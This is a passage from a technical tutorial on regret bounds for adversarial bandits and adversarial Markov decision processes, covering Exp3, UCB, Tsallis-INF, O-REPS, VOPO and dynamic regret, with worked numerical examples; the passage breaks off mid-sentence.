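At the start every weight is 1, so $W_0 = K$. In each round the sum changes by the factor

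$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_a p_t(a)\, e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(a)} \;\le\; 1 - \eta\sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a)^2,$$

because $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ when $x$ isn't negative. Next, take logarithms, use $\ln(1+x) \le x$, and add up the rounds. The final sum $W_T$ is at least as large as the weight of any single action $k$, which is $e^{-\eta \hat L_T(k)}$. Rearranging gives

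$$\sum_{t}\sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a) - \hat L_T(k) \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t}\sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a)^2.$$

This is a fact about the estimates, and averaging it over the agent's random draws turns it into one about real losses.

- In the first sum, only the action taken has a nonzero estimate, and $p_t(a_t)\cdot\ell_t(a_t)/p_t(a_t)$ is exactly the loss the agent suffered.
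- The average of $\hat L_T(k)$ is the true total loss of action $k$, because the estimates are unbiased.
- The last sum is where the variance comes in. If the agent draws action $a$, the sum for that round is $\ell_t(a)^2/p_t(a)$. This happens with probability $p_t(a)$, so the average is $\sum_a \ell_t(a)^2$, which is at most $K$.

The last step explains why the noise doesn't ruin the algorithm. The estimates are noisiest for the actions that the agent seldom takes, and those actions have little weight in the sum. The result is

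$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}.$$

A low learning rate $\eta$ makes the first term large because the agent learns slowly, and a high one makes the second term large because the agent reacts to noise. The two terms are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, where the bound is $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. With $K = 10$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the bound is about 2,146, or 0.021 per round.

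With full information, the last sum would be at most 1 per round instead of $K$, and the same argument would give a regret bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$, or 679. Seeing only one payoff per round therefore multiplies the regret bound by about $\sqrt K$. The figure of 339 for Hedge is lower than 679 because it comes from a sharper inequality.

This choice of $\eta$ depends on $T$. If the agent doesn't know how long the game will last, it can set $\eta$ to $\sqrt{\ln K/(tK)}$ in round $t$, and the bound rises to $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, or about 3,035. If payoffs cover a range wider than 1, the bound grows in proportion to that range.

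The proof compares the agent with an action $k$ fixed before the game, which is enough when the adversary is oblivious. An adaptive adversary can make the best action depend on the agent's draws, so bounding the expected regret then requires a modified algorithm. That bound would still apply only to external regret, not policy regret.

### No method can do much better

Auer and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has a regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem, even when payoffs are random rather than set by an opponent. Suppose each of ten actions pays 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.51 for one action and 0.5 for the rest. In 100,000 rounds, the agent can try each action 10,000 times on average. The mean of 10,000 payoffs is typically off by 0.005, so a lead of 0.01 is hard to detect, especially among ten candidates. An agent that misses the best action throughout loses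 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000, which is $\sqrt{KT}$.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a version with $\sqrt{KT}/20$, which is 50 in this example. Most of the gap between 50 and 2,146 comes from loose constants. The growth rates differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$, which is 1.5 for ten actions. Audibert and Bubeck removed that factor in 2009 by using a different formula for the probabilities.

In the worst case, then, an opponent who can choose any payoffs does little more damage than random payoffs whose odds make the best action hard to identify. The difference between random and adversarial rewards appears on easier problems, where one action is clearly better.

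### Exp3, UCB and methods for both cases

UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is a standard method for rewards that come from fixed distributions. In round $t$ the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\ln t}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times it has taken that action and $\alpha$ is a constant above 2. The second term is a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. If action $a$ is worse than the best one by a gap $\Delta_a$, the regret is at most the sum of $(2\alpha/\Delta_a)\ln T + \alpha/(\alpha-2)$ over the worse actions. This is logarithmic in $T$. It doesn't contradict the lower bound, since the coins in that proof get harder to tell apart as the game gets longer.

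Tsallis-INF is designed to work well whether the rewards are random or adversarial. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, start from the same estimated losses as Exp3 but turn them into probabilities with a power instead of an exponential:

$$p_t(a) = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,(\hat L(a) - x)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt t}.$$

The number $x$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the computer finds it in a few steps of Newton's method.

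The entries are upper limits on loss, calculated from each method's published bound for the router with two routes, except for the UCB entries for arbitrary rewards. Those come from the argument about predictable agents and are losses that an opponent can inflict. The entries for fixed distributions assume that the routes deliver 80% and 50% of packets on time and that UCB uses $\alpha = 3$.

| Method | Fixed distributions, 100,000 rounds | Fixed distributions, 10 million rounds | Arbitrary rewards, 100,000 rounds | Arbitrary rewards, 10 million rounds |
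|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 233 | 325 | at least 50,000 | at least 5,000,000 |
| Exp3 | 527 | 5,265 | 527 | 5,265 |
| Tsallis-INF | 252 | 332 | 1,790 | 17,890 |

Exp3 loses more reward than necessary when rewards are random, but the loss is limited. Its learning rate $\eta$ has to be low enough for the worst case, so it is slow to leave a bad action even when the evidence is clear. If we ignore the noise in the estimates, the worse of two actions has probability $1/(1+e^{\eta\Delta t})$ in round $t$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their mean rewards. The total loss from choosing it is about $(\ln 2)/\eta$, however large the gap is. With $\eta$ set for 100,000 rounds, that is about 263. *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) compares Exp3 with UCB on two actions with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, in experiments of up to ten million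 rounds. Exp3 did about as well as UCB or better in the short run, but fell behind in the long run.

UCB can perform very badly when rewards aren't random, even if the opponent can't predict every move. Zimmert and Seldin tested an environment in which the gap between the actions stays fixed while their average losses move up and down over time. One action is always better, yet UCB's regret grew almost linearly, as did the regret of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each action from its posterior distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. Thompson sampling is random, so randomness alone isn't enough. Both methods compare plain averages, so an action tried mostly when losses were low will look better than one tried mostly when losses were high.

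Tsallis-INF avoids this and still has logarithmic regret on random rewards. A rough calculation shows why. After $t$ rounds of random rewards, the worse action's estimated total is behind by about $\Delta t$. Putting this and $\eta_t = 2/\sqrt t$ into the formula gives a probability of about

$$\frac{4}{(4/t)\,(\Delta t)^2} = \frac{1}{\Delta^2 t}.$$

Each use of the worse action adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total is the sum of $1/(\Delta t)$ over the rounds, or about $(\ln T)/\Delta$. If the agent explored much less, it would be too likely to settle on the wrong action, while exploring much more would add to the regret directly.

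Earlier methods for handling both random and adversarial rewards were more complicated. In 2012, *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins) proposed an agent that assumes rewards are random, tests that assumption continually, and switches permanently to Exp3 if a test fails. When rewards are random, the tests almost never fail, so the agent almost never switches. But the bound for adversarial rewards has an extra factor of $(\ln T)^{3/2}$, which is about 39 for 100,000 rounds.

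Tsallis-INF has drawbacks too. For two routes, its adversarial bound is more than three times that of Exp3. It lacks Exp3's $\sqrt{\ln K}$ factor but has a larger constant, so its bound is smaller only when there are thousands of actions, or about 55 if neither method knows $T$ in advance. The logarithmic guarantee also assumes a single best action, although Zimmert and Seldin suspect that only their proof needs this. Their results concern pseudo-regret, which compares the agent with the action that is best on average rather than the one that turned out best in a particular run. Pseudo-regret equals expected regret for an oblivious adversary, but the two can differ for an adaptive one. Auer and Chiang proved in 2016 that no algorithm with the optimal rate on random rewards can also have the optimal expected regret against adaptive adversaries.

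UCB makes sense when the engineers control the source of the rewards, as in a simulator whose random draws they programmed. For a router on a public network, Tsallis-INF is probably the better default, since a quiet network may look random for months and then no longer look random. Exp3 is a reasonable choice if the designer expects an opponent from the start and knows roughly how long the game will last.

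### What low regret still allows

All these bounds compare the agent with the best fixed action, which may perform poorly. Suppose a router has ten routes that are clear one after another, each for a tenth of the time. If the router uses the same route throughout, it delivers 10,000 of 100,000 packets on time, whichever route it picks. Exp3 then guarantees that the router will deliver at least 7,854 packets on time on average. A router that changed route at the right moments could deliver all 100,000 on time.

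A designer who knows something about the pattern can choose a stronger comparison. If traffic depends on the hour, the router can run 24 separate copies of Exp3, one for each hour, and so compete with the best route for each hour. With two routes, the regret bound over 100,000 rounds is $\sqrt{2\cdot 24\,TK\ln K}$, or 2,580, compared with 527 for a single copy. More generally, a variant called Exp4 competes with the best of $N$ strategies, each of which recommends an action in every round. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$, which grows slowly enough with $N$ that even a thousand strategies are practical. Other variants, for rewards that switch, let the comparison change action a limited number of times.

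Low regret doesn't even mean that the agent finds the best fixed action. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, give the example of one action that always has a loss of 1 and another that always has a loss of $1 - 1/\sqrt T$. An agent that takes the worse action every time has a regret of only $\sqrt T$, or 316 in 100,000 rounds, which is within Exp3's bound. (They use this to explain why low regret is no defence against an attacker who alters the rewards to promote one action.)

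The bound on Exp3 also applies only to the average regret over the agent's random draws, and single runs can be far worse. In an example with 10,000 rounds and two actions, A has a loss of 0 per round in the first half and 1 in the second, while B has a loss of 0.29 and then 0. B is the better fixed action, with a total loss of 1,450 against 5,000. During the first half, Exp3 shifts towards A and rarely draws B. If the agent draws B once its probability is tiny, it divides the loss of 0.29 by that probability, and B's estimated total can jump so high that A's stays below it for the rest of the run. The agent then plays A for the whole second half, and its regret is about 3,550, although the bound on the average is 167.

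In the other runs, the agent switches to B and can finish with a lower total loss than either fixed action, which keeps the average regret down. The problem persists in longer games, because for any large enough $T$, an opponent can choose B's early loss so that Exp3's regret is at least $T/4$ with probability greater than 1 in 131.

The variant Exp3.P makes such runs much less likely. It mixes in uniform exploration and adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for actions it is less likely to choose. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that with probability $1-\delta$ its regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)}$. For ten actions, 100,000 rounds and 99% confidence, this is about 13,500, six times the bound on Exp3's average regret. A later variant, Exp3-IX, divides the loss by $p + \gamma$ instead of $p$, so no estimate can exceed $1/\gamma$. This lowers the bound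 to about 6,100.

None of these bounds limits when the losses occur. A regret of 2,146 over 100,000 rounds could consist of 2,146 complete failures in a row. The bounds also assume that the loss in any round is at most 1. If one action can occasionally cause a loss of 1,000, the payoffs have to be rescaled to fit this limit, and Exp3's bound becomes about 2.1 million, which allows more than 2,000 such losses.

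## Sequences of decisions when the rewards change every episode

In a bandit problem, an action affects only the payoff of the current round. The can-collecting robot has to look further ahead, because a search now may leave it with a low battery at the next step. So does a shop manager who decides each period how many items to order, an example Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour give in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009). The manager may know the distribution of demand well, but prices and storage costs change for reasons outside the shop.

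The standard model for such problems is the adversarial MDP, in which the transition probabilities stay the same but an adversary picks a new reward function for every episode. There are $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, $S$ states and $A$ actions. A state includes the step number, so a high battery at step 2 and a high battery at step 3 count as two states. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the robot's rewards would need rescaling.

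In episode $t$, the adversary first fixes a reward $r_t(s,a)$ for every state and action. The agent picks a policy $\pi_t$ without knowing these rewards and follows it to the end. With full information, it then sees the whole function $r_t$. With bandit feedback, it sees only the rewards along its own path. If $V_t^\pi$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$, the regret is

$$\max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t^\pi \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t^{\pi_t}.$$

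This is external regret with policies in place of actions. Suppose the robot works for 100 days, and on 50 of them the staff carry their cans to it. Searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low earns 6.75 on each ordinary day and 2.25 on each of the other 50, for a total of 450. Always waiting earns 3 and 9 respectively, for a total of 600. A robot that earned 550 would have a regret of at least 50.

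### Too many policies

The obvious method is to treat each policy as one action and run Hedge. The robot has 2 choices at the first step, when its battery is always high. At each of the two later steps, a policy specifies one of 2 actions for a high battery and one of 3 for a low battery, which gives 6 combinations. That makes $2\times 6\times 6 = 72$ deterministic policies, which a computer can easily handle.

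In general there are $A^S$ of them. With 100 states and 4 actions, this is $4^{100}$, or about $1.6\times 10^{60}$. Hedge's regret bound would still be good, because it depends only on the logarithm of this number. For 10 steps and a million episodes, it is

$$H\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T S\ln A} \approx 83{,}000,$$

out of a maximum possible loss of 10 million. But no computer can store $10^{60}$ weights. With bandit feedback the regret bound fails too, since the bound for Exp3 grows with the square root of the number of actions.

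Treating policies as unrelated actions discards most of the agent's information. Two policies that differ in a single state behave identically until the agent reaches that state, so the result of one is strong evidence about the other. There are two practical ways to use this structure.

### Optimising over occupancy measures

The first is to describe a policy by the probability $q(s,a)$ that it visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. These probabilities are the policy's occupancy measure. For the robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, they are as follows.

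| Step | High battery, search | Low battery, recharge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Multiplying these probabilities by the rewards and adding up gives the same 6.75 for an ordinary day and 2.25 for a carrying day. For any rewards,

$$V_t^\pi = \sum_{s,a} q^\pi(s,a)\,r_t(s,a),$$

which is linear in $q$. It isn't linear in the policy's own probabilities, because the chance of a path is the product of the choices along it.

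Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries for each step must add up to 1, and the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

$$\sum_{a} q(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Any non-negative numbers $q(s,a)$ that meet these conditions correspond to a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $q(s,a)/\sum_b q(s,b)$. This reduces the problem from choosing among $4^{100}$ policies to choosing 400 numbers under linear constraints.

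Alexander Zimin and Gergely Neu used this in 2013 for O-REPS, an algorithm for known transitions. With full information, each episode goes like this:

1. Convert the current $q_t$ into a policy and follow it.
2. Multiply each entry $q_t(s,a)$ by $e^{\eta r_t(s,a)}$, as Hedge would.
3. The new numbers usually break the constraints, so replace them with the valid occupancy measure closest to them in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

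The algorithm's third step, the correction, makes the agent plan ahead. If searching with a high battery at the second time step gives a high reward, the algorithm's second step increases the corresponding entry. But the robot can be in that state more often only if it conserves its battery at the first time step, so the correction also changes what it does there.

With bandit feedback, the agent divides each observed loss by the probability of visiting that state and action, much as Exp3 does. Up to logarithms, the regret of O-REPS grows as $H\sqrt T$ with full information and $\sqrt{HSAT}$ with bandit feedback. For the same 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and million episodes, these expressions equal about 10,000 and 63,000. No algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors.

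If the agent doesn't know the transitions, it can't check the constraint on arrivals. UC-O-REPS, which Rosenberg and Mansour (2019) introduced in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, handles this by keeping a number $q(s,a,s')$ for each state, action and next state. Any such $q$ implies transition probabilities of its own, and the algorithm allows every $q$ whose implied transitions are close enough to the observed frequencies. The permitted distance, summed over next states, is

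$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2\,n\ln(TSA/\delta)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of possible next states, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits so far and $\delta$ is the chance of error. With 10 next states and $\delta = 0.01$, the distance is 0.22 after 10,000 visits and 0.022 after a million. The algorithm recalculates it whenever the visits to some state and action have doubled.

UC-O-REPS treats every permitted $q$ as achievable, so it may plan a nonexistent route to a high-reward state. Each attempt adds visits, which reduce the permitted distance until the algorithm rules the route out.

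UOB-REPS, which Chi Jin and colleagues published in 2020, handles both unknown transitions and bandit feedback. Without knowing the transitions, the agent can't compute the probability by which it should divide a loss. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) explain in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* that UOB-REPS instead divides by the highest probability any plausible transitions would give. Dividing by too large a number makes the estimated loss too small, so unfamiliar parts of the MDP look better than they are and the agent explores them.

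The drawback of this approach is the amount of computation it needs. Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz (2025) note in *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* that these algorithms solve a high-dimensional convex problem after every episode. In the running example, that problem has almost 4,000 variables.

### Running Hedge in every state

Even-Dar and colleagues had proposed a simpler method, which puts a separate copy of Hedge (or a similar algorithm) in every state to choose among the actions there. This needs only 400 weights. But the copies can't learn from immediate rewards alone, because those leave out an action's effect on later rewards. With a low battery at the second step, for example, waiting gives a reward of 1, while searching and recharging give 0 on average, so the robot would learn to wait.

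Each copy therefore receives action values. The value $Q_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the average total reward from state $s$ at step $t$ to the end of the episode if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. If at the last step the robot will search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low, then recharging at the second step is worth 3, searching 1.5 and waiting 1, so the copy now learns to recharge.

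With known transitions and full information, the agent can compute these values exactly after each episode. It starts at the last step and works backwards:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_t(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)\,Q_t(s,a).$$

It then multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)}$ and rescales the probabilities in each state to add up to 1.

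It isn't obvious that good choices in each state add up to a good policy, because each copy's action values depend on what the later copies do. They do add up, because for any two policies $\pi^*$ and $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_s q^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $q^{\pi^*}(s)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ visits state $s$.

Let $\pi$ be the robot that always waits and $\pi^*$ the one that searches and recharges, on an ordinary day. At the first step, searching instead of waiting gains 2. At the second step, $\pi^*$ gains 2 by searching if its battery is high and loses 1 by recharging if it is low. Each happens half the time, so the average gain is 0.5. At the third step, the battery is high with probability 0.75, so the average gain is $0.75\times 2 - 0.25\times 1 = 1.25$. The gains sum to 3.75, which is the difference between the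 total rewards of $\pi^*$ and $\pi$, 6.75 and 3.

If $\pi^*$ is the best fixed policy, the weights $q^{\pi^*}(s)$ are the same in every episode, because the transitions don't change. The agent's total regret is then a weighted sum of the regrets of the separate copies. The weights add up to $H$, and since action values can be as high as $H$, each copy has a regret of at most $H\sqrt{(T\ln A)/2}$. The total is at most

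$$H^2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln A} \approx 83{,}000.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. It equals the bound for Hedge over all $4^{100}$ policies only because $S = H^2$ in the example.

Even-Dar and colleagues proved their result for an agent that never restarts, which is harder because a bad choice can leave it in a bad state. They require that the starting state stop mattering after a while under every policy, and they have the agent change its policy slowly enough that the states it visits stay close to those its current policy would visit in the long run. The requirement is strict. In *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012), Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that an MDP with deterministic transitions violates it if two different states each have an action that keeps the agent in that state. The robot example violates it too, because a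 low battery stays low forever if the robot always waits. For deterministic transitions, they replace the requirement with a much weaker one, but their regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Neither requirement is needed when the agent restarts after each episode.

### Why the agent needs a bonus

The identity weights each state by how often the best policy visits it. If the best policy goes through some state in every episode and the agent reaches it once in a thousand episodes, the agent's mistakes in that state hardly affect its own experience but count in full towards its regret. *Refined Regret for Adversarial MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a distribution mismatch. The problem is worst when the agent has to estimate action values from its own visits, since the estimates are noisiest in the states it seldom visits.

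A common remedy is to add a bonus to the rewards that makes up for the extra cost. The cleanest version is VOPO, from Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour's *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026). It starts from a sharper bound for Hedge. In any one state, the regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \eta\sum_t \operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}\big(Q_t(s,a)\big),$$

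where the variance is over the agent's random choice of action. VOPO gives each state a bonus $b_t(s)$ equal to this episode's variance term, with the later bonuses included in the action values. The agent works backwards through the episode to compute the bonuses along with the values, and then updates Hedge with their sum.

If the robot chooses evenly among three actions worth 3, 1.5 and 1, the variance is 0.72. Once the robot recharges 98% of the time, the variance is 0.06 and the bonus has nearly disappeared. The bonus is the same for every action in the state, so it doesn't affect the choice made there, but it makes earlier actions that lead to the state more attractive.

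Let $B_t^\pi$ be the average total bonus that policy $\pi$ would collect in episode $t$. Adding up Hedge's regret over the states gives

$$\sum_t\Big[\big(V_t^{\pi^*}+B_t^{\pi^*}\big)-\big(V_t^{\pi_t}+B_t^{\pi_t}\big)\Big] \;\le\; \frac{H\ln A}{\eta}+\sum_t B_t^{\pi^*}.$$

The best policy's bonus appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_t\big(V_t^{\pi^*}-V_t^{\pi_t}\big) \;\le\; \frac{H\ln A}{\eta}+\sum_t B_t^{\pi_t}.$$

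This part of the regret now depends on the variances at the states the agent itself visits. Those variances add up to no more than the variance of the episode's total reward. The total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so their sum is at most about $H^2$. Bounding each of the $H$ steps separately would have given $H^3$. With the best learning rate, the regret grows as $\sqrt{H^3T\ln A}$. Ignoring the logarithm, this is about 32,000 in the example, compared with 100,000 for the earlier bound of $H^2\sqrt T$ and 10,000 for O-REPS.

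In *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, Li and Tsuchiya (2026) instead replace the average action value in each state with a softened minimum of the losses. This makes future losses look smaller than they are, which has the same effect as a bonus. They also prove that the separate updates together solve a single optimisation problem over occupancy measures, so the two approaches are more closely related than they appear. With bandit feedback and known transitions, their bound in the example is about 118,000, compared with 200,000 for VOPO and 63,000 for O-REPS.

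When the transitions are unknown, VOPO uses estimates of them and restarts whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair doubles. It then needs a second bonus, equal to a constant divided by the number of visits and capped at $H$. This bonus encourages the agent to collect data where its transition estimates are poor, whereas the first compensates for the variability of Hedge's choices.

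### What the bounds come to

Researchers have studied the case of unknown transitions and full information for more than a decade. The table gives the leading terms, without constants or logarithms, for a million episodes of 10 steps each, with 100 states and 4 actions. The highest possible loss is 10 per episode, or 10 million in total.

| Result | Growth | Total | Per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
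| Rosenberg and Mansour (UC-O-REPS) | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | 2,000,000 | 2 |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | $\sqrt{H^6SAT}$ | 20,000,000 | 20 |
| VOPO | $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ | 632,000 | 0.63 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 200,000 | 0.2 |

The bound from Tiapkin and colleagues comes to twice the highest possible loss here, so it guarantees nothing. They aimed to improve the dependence on the number of states, $S$, and their bound grows with $\sqrt S$ rather than with $S$ as in the older bound. But it is smaller than the older bound only when $S$ exceeds $H^4$, which is 10,000 states for episodes of 10 steps.

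The entry for VOPO needs a stronger caveat, because its full bound contains another term, $H^3S^2A$. The table omits this term, which is 40 million in this example, because it grows with $T$ only through logarithms. With it included, the theorem guarantees nothing after a million episodes and only begins to after slightly more than 4 million. The term in the table becomes the larger of the two only after about 4 billion episodes. The figure for UC-O-REPS is also optimistic, since the logarithm in its confidence sets would multiply it by about 5 and bring it close to 10 million.

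These are worst-case guarantees, and an agent may do much better in practice, but someone who has to certify an agent for a million episodes can't use the 632,000 figure.

For very long runs, VOPO's regret bound is still larger than the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$, or about 3 in the example. Schlisselberg and colleagues trace this gap to the regret of the algorithm that chooses actions when the transitions are known. Their method could close the gap, apart from logarithms and terms that matter less in long runs, if someone found an algorithm for known transitions that had regret $H\sqrt T$ and chose actions at each step using only information about later steps. O-REPS has that regret but doesn't meet the second requirement, because it computes all the steps jointly.

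A small adjustment to VOPO probably won't be enough. For example, an MDP might have $H/2$ steps that are separate small decisions, each worth at most 1, followed by steps that depend on one decision worth about $H$. The small decisions together add about $H/\eta$ to the regret, so they need a high learning rate. The large decision adds about $\eta H^2T$, so it needs a low one. A single rate for both gives regret of at best $\sqrt{H^3T}$, so the states would need different learning rates that adapt to the data.

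With bandit feedback and unknown transitions, the best known regret bound is still 2,000,000, from UOB-REPS. Li and Tsuchiya matched it with a method that updates each state separately. The previous best bound for such methods was 20,000,000.

### When the opponent also controls the transitions

Everything so far relies on fixed transitions. If an opponent can change the transitions, the best fixed policy may visit a state in every episode for a while and then never reach it again. That policy then no longer has a single occupancy measure to compare O-REPS against, and the weights in the identity behind the per-state method change between episodes.

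The difficulty depends on what the agent observes. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour work out each case. If the agent learns all the transition probabilities after every episode, Hedge over all policies still has regret of order $\sqrt T$. The only obstacle is computation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that, under standard computational hardness assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in general.

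If the agent sees only its own path, the regret itself becomes exponential in the length of the episode. The proof uses something like a combination lock. The adversary picks a secret sequence of $H$ actions. Each step has a good state and a bad state. The agent stays in the good state while it follows the sequence, and one wrong action puts it in the bad state until the end of the episode. The adversary shuffles the states' labels at every step of every episode, so the agent can't tell which state it is in. The only clue is the final reward, which is slightly more likely to be 1 if the whole sequence was right.

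The agent therefore faces a bandit problem with $A^H$ actions, one for each sequence, and its regret over $T$ episodes is at least of order $\sqrt{A^HT}$. With 4 actions and 10 steps there are 1,048,576 sequences, so a million episodes aren't enough to try each one once. Sublinear regret is possible in principle after many more episodes than there are sequences, but with 50 steps that would take more than $10^{30}$ episodes.

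Smaller changes do less damage. Jin and colleagues measure the changes by their total distance from the best-fitting fixed transitions $P$:

$$C^P = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_t(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big|,$$

where the maximum is over the states at step $h$. Suppose that on 100 cold days out of 1,000, a search drains the robot's high battery with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The two probabilities each change by 0.1, which makes 0.2 per step. There are two transitions in a three-step day, so $C^P = 100\times 2\times 0.2 = 40$.

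Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T + C^P$, so the extra regret grows in proportion to the changes in the transitions. It widens the confidence sets for the transitions to allow for those changes, and adds a bonus in states where those changes could have distorted the estimates. If $C^P$ is unknown, a master algorithm chooses among several copies, each with a different guess of $C^P$. The rewards may still change without limit without adding to the bound, because regret is measured using the rewards that actually occurred. However, the full bound multiplies $C^P$ by $HS^4A$, which is 4 billion for the example with 100 states, so it shows how fast regret can grow but is too large to be a useful numerical estimate.

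The measure also suits occasional disturbances better than a permanent weak point. If an attacker controls one router on a path and misdirects packets there in every episode, $C^P$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour show that regret in this case has to grow exponentially only with the number of steps the attacker controls. For one such step in the example, the bound is about 1.3 million, plus another 2 million for learning the ordinary transitions. Each further controlled step directly after it doubles the 1.3 million. These bounds assume that the agent knows which steps are vulnerable. Their method for an agent that doesn't know adds a term of order $T^{2/3}$.

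### From tables to neural networks

All these algorithms keep separate numbers for each state. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible states, so even a bound that grows with $\sqrt S$ is too large to be useful for an agent that sees such images.

With known transitions and full information, the bounds for the per-state methods don't contain $S$, but in practice a chatbot meets only the first condition. Its state is the text so far and its action is the next word, so the transitions within a single answer are known, because each new word is added to the end of the text. Full information would require a score for every possible answer to each question, and the agent would also need exact action values for every partial answer. In practice it gets scores only for the answers it wrote, and the bound then includes the number of states.

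The update in each state resembles the methods that engineers use to train neural networks. Tiapkin and colleagues compare their updates to PPO and TRPO, two popular algorithms that also improve a policy in small steps. The identity that splits regret into states holds for any two policies, including neural networks. But a neural network lacks the bound on regret within each state, which Hedge has because it adjusts each state's probabilities independently. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so training it on one situation can change its behaviour in another, and its action values are estimates of unknown quality. The theorem for Hedge therefore does not imply that PPO will have low regret when an opponent sets the rewards.

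Some theory goes beyond tables by assuming that every policy's action values are a linear function of $d$ known features. The regret then depends on $d$ instead of $S$. Dai and colleagues achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ with bandit feedback if the agent has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state without adding to the regret. Without a simulator, they also assume that the transitions are linear in the features, and the regret grows as $T^{8/9}$. For a million episodes of 10 steps, the powers of $T$ and $H$ alone in that bound come to about 36 million, more than three times the highest possible loss. Later work has lowered the rate to $\sqrt T$ with an impractically slow algorithm and $T^{3/4}$ with an efficient one, according to *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026).

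A neural network learns its features during training, so they aren't fixed in advance, and there is usually no way to check that every policy's action values are linear in them. An engineer who needs one of these guarantees has to choose a problem small enough for a table, such as a stockroom that holds at most a hundred items, and accept that the guarantee is of little use until the agent has run for a very long time.

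## Tracking rewards that drift or switch

An agent can have no external regret and still do badly when the best choice changes. Suppose a router sends one packet per round for a million rounds. Route A delivers 90% of packets on time in the first half and 10% in the second, while route B does the opposite. A router that always uses the same route delivers about 500,000 packets on time and has essentially no external regret, because the other route would have delivered about as many. A router that switches from A to B halfway delivers about 900,000.

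Dynamic regret counts the missing 400,000. If $\mu_t(a)$ is the mean reward of action $a$ in round $t$, the dynamic regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a \mu_t(a)-\mu_t(a_t)\Big).$$

### Why change has to be limited

Suppose an adversary tosses a fair coin before each of $T$ rounds. On heads, action A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and on tails the rewards are swapped. The agent can only guess, so it receives 1/2 per round on average, while the best sequence of actions receives 1. Its dynamic regret averages $T/2$ over the coin tosses, so it must be at least $T/2$ on some sequence. Therefore, no algorithm can have sublinear dynamic regret on every sequence.

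External regret is much easier to keep low here. Over 1,000 rounds, the better of the two fixed actions earns only about 513, so the agent's external regret is about 13, while its dynamic regret is 500.

Any useful bound on dynamic regret therefore needs an assumption about how the rewards change, as *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) points out. One option is to limit the number of changes. Let $L$ be the number of stretches during which the mean rewards stay the same, which is one more than the number of changes. Another is the variation budget, which Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) applied to bandits in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*. It limits the total movement of the means:

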